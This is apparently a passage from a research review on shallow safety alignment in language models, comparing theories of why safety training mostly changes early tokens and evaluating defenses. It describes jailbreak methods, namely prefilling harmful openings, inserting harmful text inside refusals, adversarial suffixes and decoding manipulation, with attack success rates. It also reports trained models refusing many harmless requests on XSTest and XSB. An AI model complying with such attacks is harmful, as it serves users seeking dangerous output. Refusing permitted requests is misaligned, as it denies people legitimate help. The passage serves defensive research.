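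### Why later tokens get a weaker signal

Training moves the model's weights in the direction that lowers expected harm. Young shows that the gradient of expected harm is a sum with one term for each position:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the direction to move the weights to make token $y_t$ more probable. Its covariance with $h_t$ depends on how strongly the choice of token affects expected harm. If every possible token leaves expected harm the same, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing. Changes in expected harm at other positions drop out of the term because earlier ones are already fixed when the model chooses $y_t$ and later ones average to zero.

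In the example, small increases in the log-odds of recovering lower expected harm by 0.08 per unit, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)). Suppose training has reduced the chance of complying to 0.01. Only one response in a hundred then reaches the point where recovery matters, so the harm information at the second token falls to 0.0016. The training signal for recovery falls with it, to a fiftieth of its former strength. The signal at the first token also becomes about 25 times weaker, because little harm is left to remove.

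The two positions differ much more if the model rarely recovers to begin with. With compliance back at 0.5 but recovery at 0.001, the harm information is about 0.25 at the first token and 0.0005 at the second.

The paper's main result is that if the first k tokens fully determine whether a response is harmful, all later tokens have zero harm information and contribute nothing to the gradient. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon. When the outcome is nearly settled, a position's contribution is at most proportional to the square root of its harm information.

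Young also derives how far a fully trained model should diverge from the base model. For small λ, the per-token divergence at position t, averaged over the model's own responses, is at most proportional to $\lambda^2 I_t$. If the opening tokens carry most of the harm information, the divergence should be low everywhere else, which matches the profile Qi and colleagues measured. Prefilling would then work because the attacker supplies the tokens up to the horizon, and the model has to continue from a point where safety training provided no training signal.

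### A penalty for failing to recover

Young's remedy adds a term to the training objective that penalises the model, at every position in a harmful text, for failing to recover. The term needs a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", and a source of harmful beginnings, which the model need not have written. At each position t of these texts, the penalty is $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ times the probability that the next token is not a recovery token. The weight μ sets the overall strength, and the discount γ, which is at most 1, can reduce the penalty at later positions.

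Beyond the harm horizon, the best response to this penalty has a simple form. If the base model recovers with probability $p_0$ and the penalty at that position is β, the trained model recovers with probability

$$p^* = \sigma\big(\mathrm{logit}(p_0) + \beta\big)$$

where logit converts a probability to log-odds and σ converts it back. The penalty simply adds β to the log-odds. The price, in per-token divergence from the base model, is

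$$\beta p^* - \ln\big(1 - p_0 + p_0 e^{\beta}\big)$$

With a base recovery probability of 0.001 and a penalty of 5, the recovery probability rises to about 0.13, and the divergence from the base model is about 0.51 nats. A model that had this chance at each of ten successive tokens would recover within them about 75% of the time. However, the formula covers only the next token, and Young's examples of recovery tokens include "I", which can also continue a harmful answer.

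The discount has a large effect late in a response. With γ at 0.99, a penalty that starts at 5 has shrunk to about 1.85 by position 100, where it would raise the same base probability only to 0.006. With γ at 1 the penalty does not shrink, but the model then diverges from the base model at every position, so the total divergence grows with the length of the response. Some harmful beginnings also make recovery extremely improbable under the base model. If the base probability is one in a million, an even chance of recovery requires a penalty of about 13.8 and adds about 6.2 nats of divergence at that position alone. Young expects deeper training to reduce fluency or knowledge somewhat for this reason.

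A correction in an appendix favours the defender. The penalty applies to harmful beginnings from an outside source, while the KL term averages over the model's own responses. The objective therefore allows a large divergence on beginnings that the model almost never writes, because they count for very little in the KL term. The effective penalty on them is much larger than β.

### Gaps between the theorems and the measured profile

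The same difference between the two kinds of text weakens Young's explanation of the profile. The theorem about the trained model averages the divergence over the model's own responses, whereas the profile was measured on fixed harmful answers.

In the two-token example, with λ at 1 and no recovery penalty, Young's formula for positions where harm is still undecided implies that the ideal model adds 1 to the log-odds of recovery after a complying first token. This raises the probability of recovery from 0.2 to about 0.40 and produces a divergence of 0.109 nats at that point, however rarely the model complies. The theorem multiplies this figure by the frequency of compliance, which gives 0.055 nats if the model complies half the time and 0.001 if it complies once in a hundred responses. An experimenter who supplied the complying token, as Qi and colleagues did, would find 0.109 nats in both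 cases.

A small average in the theorem therefore doesn't imply a low curve in the measured profile. The claim that shallow training is optimal also needs qualifying, because the ideal solution in the example raises recovery wherever the outcome is still undecided. The exploration problem that Qi and colleagues already described may keep real training from ever reaching that solution, but it affects how fast a model learns, not what the objective rewards.

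The harm horizon is also hard to define, because it depends partly on the shallowness it is meant to explain. Ten tokens into a harmful answer, the text usually contains nothing useful to the person who asked, and if the model refused at that point, the whole response would be harmless. The early tokens determine the outcome only because the model rarely switches to a refusal later. If it were trained to do so, the horizon would lie much further into the response.

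Other assumptions limit the result further:

- The theorem gives an upper bound. Low harm information implies a low average divergence, but high harm information doesn't imply a high one, so Young's statement that the divergence "tracks" harm information is too strong.
- The bound holds for small λ, when training moves the model only slightly. Safety training that turns a model which mostly complies into one which almost always refuses is not a small change.
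- The KL penalty in the formula refers to the base model, not to the SFT version that developers usually use, and the profile includes the effects of SFT too.
- The main theorem gives each position its own parameters, whereas a real model uses the same weights everywhere.

Young argues in an appendix that because all positions share the same weights, an update driven by the first token also changes predictions at the fiftieth. The divergence can therefore be above zero at late positions even if nothing there affects harm. According to the appendix, these incidental changes do not make recovery more likely. If so, an aligned model given a long harmful beginning should differ from its base model but be no more likely to recover. Researchers could test this by measuring divergence and recovery probability together, and Young already recommends measuring recovery at several positions. If the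 prediction is right, higher divergence at late positions is not evidence of deeper safety.

The paper lists several limitations, some of which overlap with those above. Young concedes that the zero-gradient result shows where training acts on the model, not where its behaviour changes, since a base model may already be safe or unsafe at late positions. The equilibrium describes where optimisation would end, and training may stop well before that. Developers also use a reward model because they don't have a true harm function, and its score may be settled earlier or later in a response than a person's judgement would be. Each request has its own pattern of harm information, and the theory has no rule for combining these patterns into one profile.

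### Tokens that are already predictable

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, look for the cause of the profile in the text that models train on. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict most of what follows, so training changes its predictions there very little. They call this tendency to continue in the same direction autoregressive consistency, and it also keeps a harmful answer going once it has started.

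Supervised fine-tuning pushes up each target token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) with a strength of one minus the probability the model already gives that token. A refusal's first token with a probability of 0.05 gets a push of 0.95, while a later token with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, that if the base model gives every token after some position a probability above 1−ε, the gradient at those later positions shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of ε. If the updates are small enough, the distributions at those positions then stay close to the base model's throughout training.

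Lyu and colleagues' measurements support a much weaker version of the assumption. They recorded the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each actual next token in the refusals and harmful answers from Qi and colleagues' 256 triplets. The average rose steeply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues point out that this is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do, and present it as a soft version of the assumption. But at 0.5 the push on a token is still half its maximum, and the bound in the proof becomes too loose to rule anything out. The average may also hide a mixture of tokens that are almost certain and tokens that are still quite open.

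For supervised fine-tuning, the proof covers only positions inside refusals, because the training data contain nothing else, but the divergence profile describes positions inside harmful answers. Training on refusals affects harmful answers only indirectly, through the shared weights, so the predictability of refusals can't fully explain the low part of the curve. The argument fits DPO better, because its rejected response can be a harmful answer.

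Lyu and colleagues ran a training experiment with a control that Qi and colleagues lacked. They further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways, each using the same requests and refusals mixed with harmless instructions. In the first, each refusal came directly after the request, as it normally does. In the second, it came after the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer, as in safety recovery examples. In the third, they inserted the harmful text into a refusal, at whichever of 32 random positions made the current model most likely to continue the harmful text. They also introduced an attack in which harmful text appears after a refusal has begun. The table gives the attack success rates on HEx-PHI for two lengths of harmful text.

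| Further training of Llama-2-7B-Chat | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after a harmful beginning | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Refusals after the worst of 32 positions | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

More training on ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable, while training on the same refusals placed after a harmful beginning reduced the attack success rate at 25 tokens from 75.3% to 3.8%. Extra refusal training alone is therefore unlikely to explain the augmented model's gains. The protection against text at the start carried over only partly to text inside a refusal, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that depth is a helpful but incomplete goal.

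The absolute rates need some caution because of how Lyu and colleagues measured them. They let the model write 50 more tokens and counted the attack as successful if no phrase from a list of refusals appeared. This method can count harmless text as harmful, and it favours a model trained to produce stock refusals. They also did not measure the divergence profiles of the three versions, so the experiment shows how the training data affected resistance but does not test whether the profile would have predicted it.

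On 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of tests for attacks, the success rate of adversarial suffixes also fell from 34.5% for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat to 2.5% after worst-case training. But that comparison leaves out the version trained on ordinary recovery examples, so the improvement may not come from choosing the worst position.

### Training that stops before it is complete

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe late positions as undertrained and give two reasons why the training signal should fade along a response. First, they believe the longer context that late tokens depend on dilutes the gradient. Second, early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while late tokens receive them from few.

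This account does not easily explain why safety training in particular should be shallow, because both reasons apply to any text a model learns from. Zhang and Wu found that models learned facts fairly evenly across positions, which should not happen if the signal always faded. Bach and colleagues define a measure of the gradient at each position, but their experiments compare output distributions and attack success instead.

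To locate the supposed gaps, the paper counts base-favoured tokens, which are tokens to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. It counts them as the model continues harmful requests with an adversarial beginning, and again on ordinary instructions. At the first few positions there were about 45 in the harmful setting and 30 in the ordinary one, and from position 15 onwards about 35 and 25. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. According to the paper, the comparison was between the base version of Llama 3.1 and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the change of release.

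It is doubtful that these counts show incomplete learning. Probabilities add up to one, so when training makes some tokens more likely it must make others less likely, and those become base-favoured. A word like "Sure" at the start of a harmful answer would be base-favoured because safety training had suppressed it. The counts are also highest at the opening tokens, where training changed the model most. After the remedy that Bach and colleagues propose, the most common base-favoured tokens became more frequent. They take this as confirmation that their penalty works, but a sign of incomplete learning should become rarer once the learning is complete.

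The decoding experiment is more informative. At each step, it compared the base and post-trained models' scores for every token and lowered the scores of tokens the base model favoured, in proportion to the gap. This exaggerated whatever post-training had changed. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reduced the success rate of a four-token prefill attack from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on most general benchmarks changed by a point or two, but the score on ToxiGen, which tests recognition of toxic statements, fell from 53.3 to 48.6.

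Exaggerating the change made by post-training stopped the harmful answers, which should not have happened if post-training had changed nothing relevant to safety after a harmful beginning. This result counts against Young's prediction about late positions, or at least suggests that the horizon lies beyond the fourth token. It is consistent with post-training pushing late tokens in the right direction, but too weakly.

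Another possible explanation is that the intervention partly broke the text, and human raters counted an attack as successful only if the response got the top score for harmfulness. Under normal decoding, the divergence from the base model was about 1.8 nats at the start and 0.5 at late positions. With the intervention, it was between 10 and 6 nats. At 10 nats, the tokens that the modified model picks are typically about 22,000 times likelier than under the base model, which puts the text far from ordinary language.

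Bach and colleagues then used the same idea in training. Their targeted completion method penalises the 100 tokens with the largest gap in favour of the base model, and trains the model to imitate a teacher that slightly exaggerates the aligned model's differences from its base. The attacks started the model's response to each of 384 requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, with a complete harmful opening.

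| Model | Prefilling success before | After targeted completion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

All four models became harder to attack, with little change on general benchmarks, but attacks on the Qwen-2.5 model still succeeded in over 40% of cases. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Bach and colleagues also tested the augmentation recipe of Qi and colleagues, which allowed 0.8% of attacks to succeed, compared with 0.5% when base-favoured tokens were penalised. The difference is one response out of 384, so this comparison gives no reason to think that penalising those tokens works better than showing the model how to recover.

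### Refusal as a state the model cannot leave

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, ask how deep safety training should go. They define safety depth as the position in a response at which the model refuses, and they treat the language model as a Markov chain, a system in which the probability of moving to each state depends only on the current state. A language model fits this description if each possible text in its context window counts as one state, although the number of states is then enormous.

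They represent fine-tuning as a series of small changes to the table of transition probabilities, all in a fixed direction that favours staying in a refusal. Each change is smaller than the one before by a factor γ. The theorem states how many steps T make a refusal state absorbing to within δ, meaning that the model leaves it with a probability of at most δ:

$$T > \frac{\ln(\delta(1-\gamma))}{\ln \gamma} - 1$$

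With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, this gives 65 steps. The theorem also requires the changes to be large enough relative to the transition probabilities at the start. Kao and colleagues define the largest achievable safety depth as the last refusal state that meets both conditions.

The formula for the number of steps does not include the position, so it gives the same number for a refusal at the first token as for one at the hundredth. Only the required size of the changes differs between states, and that depends on the starting probabilities, which are inputs to the model. In the paper's own example, the formula raises the probability of staying in a refusal from 0.7 to well above 1, and the table has to be rescaled to keep it valid. Since the model assumes a steady push towards refusal at the chosen depth, it doesn't explain why ordinary safety training provides no such push. Young makes a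 similar criticism.

Kao and colleagues also assume that a model never leaves a refusal once it has produced one. Experiments by Lyu and colleagues contradict this. Llama-2-7B-Chat, further trained on ordinary refusals, abandoned its refusal in 76.6% of cases when 25 tokens of harmful text appeared inside it.

The practical proposals depend less on the theorem. Qi and colleagues chose the length of each harmful beginning at random. Kao and colleagues instead rotate the phrases of a training example through every cyclic order, so that the refusal appears at each position in turn and the dataset's size is known in advance. *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*, the version published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, reports better safety scores across six models.

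They also argue that an ensemble of models can make up for shallow training in each one. Suppose four models each fail to refuse half the time, their failures are independent, and one refusal is enough to stop the response. The ensemble would then fail in only about 6% of cases. Models with similar training probably fail on many of the same inputs, so the real benefit would be smaller.

### Whether better data would be enough

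Young is the most pessimistic, arguing that deep safety training requires a change of objective, "not better optimization or more data". The comparison by Lyu and colleagues contradicts this if "more data" means data of every kind. Two of their three versions had the same loss and the same refusals, and differed only in whether a harmful beginning came before the refusal. Adding the harmful beginning made prefilling with 25 tokens about twenty times less successful.

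Young's theorems don't rule this out, because they apply to training on responses that the model writes itself, and more of those responses would add few harmful beginnings. The proposed recovery penalty uses harmful beginnings from another source, so it also depends on a change of data. Young presents the penalty as an explanation of why data augmentation works.

Kao and colleagues are the most optimistic about data, since they reach a chosen depth mainly by rearranging the training examples. Bach and colleagues attribute the problem to how all autoregressive models learn and add a penalty to correct it. But on the one model where they compared the penalty with recovery examples, the examples worked almost as well.

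Lyu and colleagues take a position in between. They accept that recovery examples help, but want developers to keep searching for the harmful text from which the current model is least likely to recover. This search improved all three models they tested when the harmful text was inside a refusal, but gave mixed results when it was at the start. On Gemma-2-9B, the version trained with the search failed in 13.8% of cases at 25 tokens, compared with 7.1% for the version trained on ordinary recovery examples.

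## The case that divergence is the wrong thing to measure

Qi and colleagues disagree with Young about why the divergence falls after the opening tokens, but both treat the fall as a sign of shallow safety training. A sceptic can object that training may change a model's predictions deep into a harmful answer without making it safer, and that a model may be hard to attack even if its divergence there is low. Qi and colleagues conceded the first point when they cautioned that KL divergence is a neutral measure. By itself, it can't show whether the augmented model moved in a safer direction.

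### A large divergence with no change in safety

Suppose only three tokens can come next at some point in a harmful answer. One begins a refusal, and the other two continue the answer in different words.

| Next token | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Begins a refusal | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Harmful continuation A | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Harmful continuation B | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The per-token divergence is

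$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.01} + 0.09\ln\frac{0.09}{0.90} + 0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.09} \approx 0 - 0.21 + 2.07 \approx 1.87 \text{ nats}$$

If A begins a paragraph and B begins a numbered list, training has changed only the layout. The model still refuses at this point 1% of the time. Yet the divergence is almost as large as the 1.99 nats in the first worked example, where training raised the chance of a refusal from 0.10 to 0.95. Training that lowered the chance of a refusal from 0.95 to 0.10 would produce 2.38 nats, so losing refusals would produce a higher divergence than gaining them.

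Sorting the vocabulary into tokens that begin a refusal and tokens that don't makes it possible to split the divergence exactly. If the aligned model refuses with probability r and the base model with probability $r_0$, then

$$D = \underbrace{r\ln\frac{r}{r_0} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-r_0}}_{\text{change in refusing}} + \underbrace{r\,D_{\text{refusal}} + (1-r)\,D_{\text{other}}}_{\text{change in wording}}$$

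Here $D_{\text{refusal}}$ compares how the two models distribute probability among the refusal tokens, and $D_{\text{other}}$ does the same for all other tokens. In the three-token example, the first part is zero and the change in wording accounts for all 1.87 nats.

The part of the divergence that matters for safety can be quite small. Suppose training raises the chance of a refusal from 0.01 to 0.10 at each of ten successive tokens and changes nothing else. The divergence is only 0.14 nats at each token, but the chance that the model refuses somewhere in those ten tokens rises from about 10% to 65%. A model whose divergence levels off at 0.14 nats can therefore be much safer than one whose divergence levels off at 1.87.

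Published profiles show only total divergence. *SAVeR²*, for example, interprets its model's high divergence on a safety dataset as a deep and lasting change in reasoning and final answer. The curve does show a lasting change, but it would look the same if much of that change were in the wording.

### Divergence that comes from style and particular words

Post-training changes a model's style as well as its refusals, and Bach and colleagues found that most of the tokens their base model favoured were punctuation, formatting and common words. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* separated the effect of a word from the effect of its position. However, it compared Qwen3-0.6B with the same model instructed to refuse, rather than an aligned model with its base, and it averaged the two directions of KL divergence.

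The divergence peaked within the first ten tokens and faded after about the thirtieth, much as in the profile from Qi and colleagues. The researchers then ranked the tokens by the average divergence where they occurred. The top ten included words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", as well as the word "Title" and the asterisks that start bold text. For these tokens, the token itself accounted for more of the divergence than its position could.

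This is good evidence that plotting divergence against position can hide an effect of wording, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers picked the ten tokens because their divergence was high, so the token-specific share was likely to be large for them and may be much smaller for the rest of the vocabulary. The method can also underestimate this share. If most responses began with "Sure", the average at position 1 would mainly reflect the divergence at "Sure", and the method would attribute the word's effect to its position.

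Formatting tokens are also hard to classify. A title or bold heading often opens the document that the user asked for, and a model instructed to refuse would not write one, so *Reducing the Safety Tax* counts these tokens as part of the safety signal. In a comparison with a base model, the same tokens might reflect only a preference for bold headings, but removing all formatting tokens from a profile could also remove some of the safety effect.

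One result in the same paper shows that a model can become much safer while its predictions remain far from those of a safe reference, since two models can both refuse reliably in different words. The reference was Qwen3-0.6B with a safety instruction. A version of the model fine-tuned on its own refusals still differed substantially from this reference throughout the response, but the success rate of prefilling attacks on it had fallen from 51.2% to 5.7%. A second version, which the researchers trained to match the reference token by token, came much closer to it and reduced the rate to 2.3%, so the first version had already achieved most of the improvement.

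Restricting the sum to safety tokens, as *SafeSteer* does in its training loss, would handle the three-token example, because the refusal token has the same probability in both models and the restricted sum is therefore zero. But the restricted sum is not a true divergence and can be negative. With the aligned model first, a rise in the chance of a refusal from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 0.23, while a fall from 0.10 to 0.01 subtracts only 0.02. A profile built this way would show gains in safety clearly but barely show losses.

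### Safety without deep divergence

The other half of the objection is that a model can be safe without deep divergence. Lyu and colleagues define a model as shallowly aligned if it behaves safely over the first few tokens and its later predictions stay close to the base model's. They expect such a model to continue any harmful beginning that extends past those first tokens. This follows only if the base model would also continue. If the base model already tended to break off harmful answers, safety training would need to change little, and the aligned model would be safe with a divergence near zero. A defence that intervenes while the model is writing would also leave the weights, and therefore the divergence profile, unchanged.

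*ShallowDefend*, from the University of California, Davis, and Microsoft Research, accepts that the start of a response largely determines the rest and tries to use this for defence. Before each reply, the model writes one line assessing what the user wants and another with its decision, COMPLY or REFUSE, then writes the reply with both lines in its context. This is meant to resist attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages so that no single message looks alarming.

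The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, rewarding only the last turn. In one version, a simple rule rewarded the model if its decision matched the conversation's label, harmful or harmless, and it also wrote a reply. In the other, a separate model judged the reply, and the model being trained could also redirect the user to something safe. The table gives the share of safe replies, both averaged over five sets of multi-turn attacks and for the human-written set alone. It also gives the share of harmless requests refused on XSTest and XSB, two tests of excessive caution.

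| Model | Safe, average | Safe, human attacks | Refused, XSTest | Refused, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama, instructions only | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama, trained with the rule | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama, trained with the judge | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen, instructions only | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
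| Qwen, trained with the rule | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen, trained with the judge | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

The best competing methods, trained on the same data, reached 86.3% on Llama and 85.7% on Qwen. The gains in safety are large, but some of them may come from refusing more often. With the rule-based reward, Qwen refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB, compared with about one in six before.

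#### What the ShallowDefend profile measured

*ShallowDefend* explains the gains using the divergence between the trained model and an untrained one with the same instructions, which peaked near the decision and then faded. The paper concludes that training changes how the model assesses the request and decides, and that the two models write much the same reply once the decision is made. If so, a model could become much safer while its later predictions hardly changed.

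The way the researchers measured the curve does not support this reading. For each conversation, they used a fixed text that the original model had written without the new instructions, and that text contains no assessment or decision. They found the usual position of the decision in different responses, written by the trained model, and marked the same position on the graph. In the measured text, that position falls in the middle of an ordinary answer. The peak therefore can't show the model committing to a decision, and the decline after it can't result from a decision already made. One possible explanation is that both models still gave some probability to starting the missing assessment late, and that this became less likely as the answer went on.

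The curve is also hard to compare with the one from Qi and colleagues for two other reasons. The original Llama model replied safely to 54.5% of the attacks built on AdvBench, so the fixed texts probably include many refusals as well as harmful answers. And the paper's "base" model had already been through instruction tuning and safety training, so the curve can show what the extra reinforcement learning changed, but not how deep the model's safety training goes as a whole.

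#### What happened when the researchers changed the decision

The researchers also took 104 conversations held out of training, replaced the model's assessment and decision with fixed ones, and let it write only the reply. When they forced the decision to REFUSE, even the untrained models replied safely every time. Forcing it to COMPLY made the untrained models much less safe, while the trained ones stayed far safer.

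The result with COMPLY contradicts the idea that the trained and untrained models converge after the decision. If training had changed only the choice between COMPLY and REFUSE, fixing that choice would have removed the difference between the two models. Training must also have changed the replies, but the divergence curve, measured on texts without a decision, did not clearly show this.

In a second test, the researchers forced a refusal decision and then prefilled the start of a harmful reply. A handful of harmful tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama models resisted short prefills well and weakened gradually as the prefills grew longer. The trained Qwen models improved only a little, and with longer prefills they were about as vulnerable as the untrained ones. *ShallowDefend* acknowledges that its protection fails against an attacker who can write far enough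 into the model's response, and says it was designed for attackers who control only the user's messages.

Decoding manipulation gave a more favourable result. The researchers sampled twelve responses to each of 104 direct harmful requests across a range of settings. The trained models switched to COMPLY in at most 0.2% of cases. In the untrained Llama model, the few responses that switched were harmful about two thirds of the time. Training had little room to improve the results, because even in the untrained models at most 9% of requests produced a harmful response in any sample. The test suggests that a model can block this attack with a sufficiently reliable early decision, even if it cannot recover later.

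The strength of the paper's evidence against the need for depth therefore depends on the attacker. Against attackers who can only send messages, removing the decision line reduced robustness more than any other change the researchers tried, and a version trained only on the tokens before the reply was still robust. This is consistent with most of the robustness coming from an early decision, although training on those tokens updates shared weights, which can change the reply too. For prefilling, the results fit the view of Qi and colleagues better, since the Qwen models gained little protection past the decision and lost it quickly.

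### Measures that show the direction of a change

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, use a measure that can be positive or negative. Signed suppression compares the probabilities that an unaligned and an aligned model give to the token that actually comes next in a harmful answer h:

$$S_t = \log \pi_{\text{unaligned}}(h_t \mid x, h_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(h_t \mid x, h_{<t})$$

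A positive value means training made this token less likely. The sum of the values over all positions is the logarithm of the factor by which the whole answer became less likely. These values are easier to interpret than a divergence over the full vocabulary because they concern the harmful text itself.

Signed suppression still depends on the exact wording. In the three-token example, it is +2.30 if the test answer continues with A and −2.30 if it continues with B, although the model is equally unsafe in both cases. Averaging over many answers helps only if they come from a suitable source. If the unaligned model wrote them, the expected signed suppression at each position equals the KL divergence with the unaligned model as the first argument. This is never negative, so the average no longer shows a direction. Harmful answers from a third source avoid this problem, but again, the tested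 models might never write such text.

The training method also affects how strong a high value is as evidence. The DPO loss includes the log-probability of the rejected answer relative to a reference model, which is the same quantity summed over the answer with the sign reversed. DPO therefore directly rewards signed suppression on the training answers. Kumar and colleagues train with DPO, so a high value on similar answers partly confirms that the training worked as designed. However, they use reference models whose built-in refusals others have removed, rather than purely pretrained ones, which is an advantage because the reference and trained models should differ less in tone and format.

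Another way to find the direction is to look at which tokens gained probability. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes a method that improves a response over several iterations while the model is in use. The researchers tracked the divergence at each position and listed the tokens whose probability had risen or fallen most. For 50 harmful requests, they counted how often words such as "cannot", "illegal" and "unethical" appeared among the ten largest gains at each position. This check takes little compute and would reveal whether punctuation caused most of the divergence. But the listed words can also appear in harmful text, and the list can miss a refusal phrased in unusual words.

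Recovery probability is closer to what a developer wants to know, and there are two ways to estimate it. One adds up the probabilities of tokens that usually begin a refusal, as in the formula Young derives. The other samples many continuations of a harmful beginning and has a judge decide whether the model stopped in each one. Sampling counts refusals in any wording and can reveal a model that apologises and then carries on, but it takes far more computation. If recovery happens once in a hundred attempts, a researcher needs about 300 samples from a single beginning to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

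The table compares the three quantities at one position of a harmful answer, using invented numbers. Except in the first row, the probabilities of all other tokens change in proportion. The signed suppression values are for a harmful answer that continues with A.

| Change made by training | Divergence | Signed suppression | Recovery probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps two harmful wordings | 1.87 | +2.30 | 0.01 before and after |
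| Makes a refusal more likely | 0.14 | +0.10 | from 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Makes a refusal less likely | 0.07 | −0.10 | from 0.10 to 0.01 |
| Changes nothing in a base model that is already safe | 0 | 0 | 0.90 before and after |

Only the recovery probability identifies the last model as safe, because it measures one model's behaviour rather than the difference between two models. For the same reason, it can't show whether safety training caused that behaviour unless the researcher also measures it in the base model. It can also miss a model that avoids harmful output another way, such as by drifting into vague and useless text. And it is so close to a direct measure of whether a prefilling attack succeeds that it does little to explain why an attack failed.

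Measuring divergence on harmless requests as a control, as in *SAVeR²*, can reveal a general change of style, but it doesn't show whether the model became more or less safe either. Divergence that is high only on harmful requests could reflect a loss of safety, and high divergence on harmless requests could come from a new tone or from refusing too much. The control therefore works best alongside one of the measures that do show whether safety increased or decreased.

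### Divergence as an indicator alongside attack tests

Qi and colleagues can accept most of these objections without giving up their main claim. They call the augmented model's higher curve a "positive indicator", and directly after the caveat about neutrality they turn to tests with prefilling, adversarial suffixes and decoding manipulation. They base their claim that the model is safer on the results of those attacks. The divergence has the more limited purpose of showing where in the response training changed the model, and measuring it doesn't require a judge, a list of refusal words or a large number of samples.

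Divergence also supports some conclusions more firmly when it is low. The part that comes from refusing can't be larger than the total, so a small total limits how much training could have changed the chance of a refusal. If the base model refuses with probability 0.01 at some position and the divergence there is 0.005 nats, the aligned model refuses with probability at most about 0.02. Divergence that low would be strong evidence that training had added almost no ability to recover at that position.

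The limit weakens quickly as the divergence rises. Bach and colleagues measured about 0.5 nats at late positions in Llama 3.1. With the same base model probability of 0.01, this would allow the aligned model to break off and refuse with a probability of up to 0.22 at each token. At that rate, it would break off within ten tokens about 92% of the time. But the 0.5 nats could also come entirely from a preference for different wording, and then the aligned model would be no more likely to break off than its base model. Low divergence at late positions, relative to the peak, is therefore not enough to show that safety training is shallow.

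Using divergence as an indicator also assumes that it rises and falls with resistance to attacks. In the original experiment, both were higher in the augmented model than in Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the same recovery examples produced both changes. A comparison of two models can't show whether divergence would predict resistance in a model trained some other way.

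## Does deeper divergence predict resistance to prefilling and decoding manipulation?

Comparing the augmented model with Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model it came from, provides a first test of whether divergence predicts resistance to attack. The augmented model diverges much more from the base model at late token positions. When Qi and colleagues attacked both models without changing their weights, the augmented model gave fewer harmful responses under nearly every attack. The improvement was largest for attacks that resembled the augmented model's training, such as prefilling, and smallest for requests disguised as programming tasks. These results are stronger evidence that deeper training increases resistance than that divergence predicts which models will resist.

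### Prefilling within and just beyond the trained range

For the prefilling test, Qi and colleagues began the model's response with the first tokens of an answer from Harmful HEx-PHI and let the model write the rest, repeating this for all 330 answers. They left out the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, because the attack generally works better without it. The table gives the attack success rates. The rates for 5 to 40 prefilled tokens are averages over three runs, and the others come from another test in the paper's appendix.

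| Harmful tokens fixed | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Augmented model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| 80 | 48.2% | 4.5% |
| 160 | 47.9% | 6.7% |

With five harmful tokens prefilled, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave fully harmful responses to about 139 of the 330 requests, and the augmented model did so for about nine. The original model's rate at five tokens is nearly three quarters of the highest rate in the table. One would expect this steep early rise if most of the model's protection lay in the opening tokens of its responses.

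The original aligned model's rate of harmful answers never rises above 57.0%, although the base model answered 68.6% of the same requests harmfully without any prefill. If safety training had no effect after the opening tokens, a harmful prefill should have brought the aligned model closer to the base model. Some resistance therefore seems to survive at later positions, though the two tests may have differed in other ways.

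The original model's rate also falls by about nine points between 40 and 80 tokens. A longer harmful text may make the harm more obvious, so the model breaks off more often. It may also leave less for the model to add, if the original answer was short. The divergence profile can't distinguish between these possibilities.

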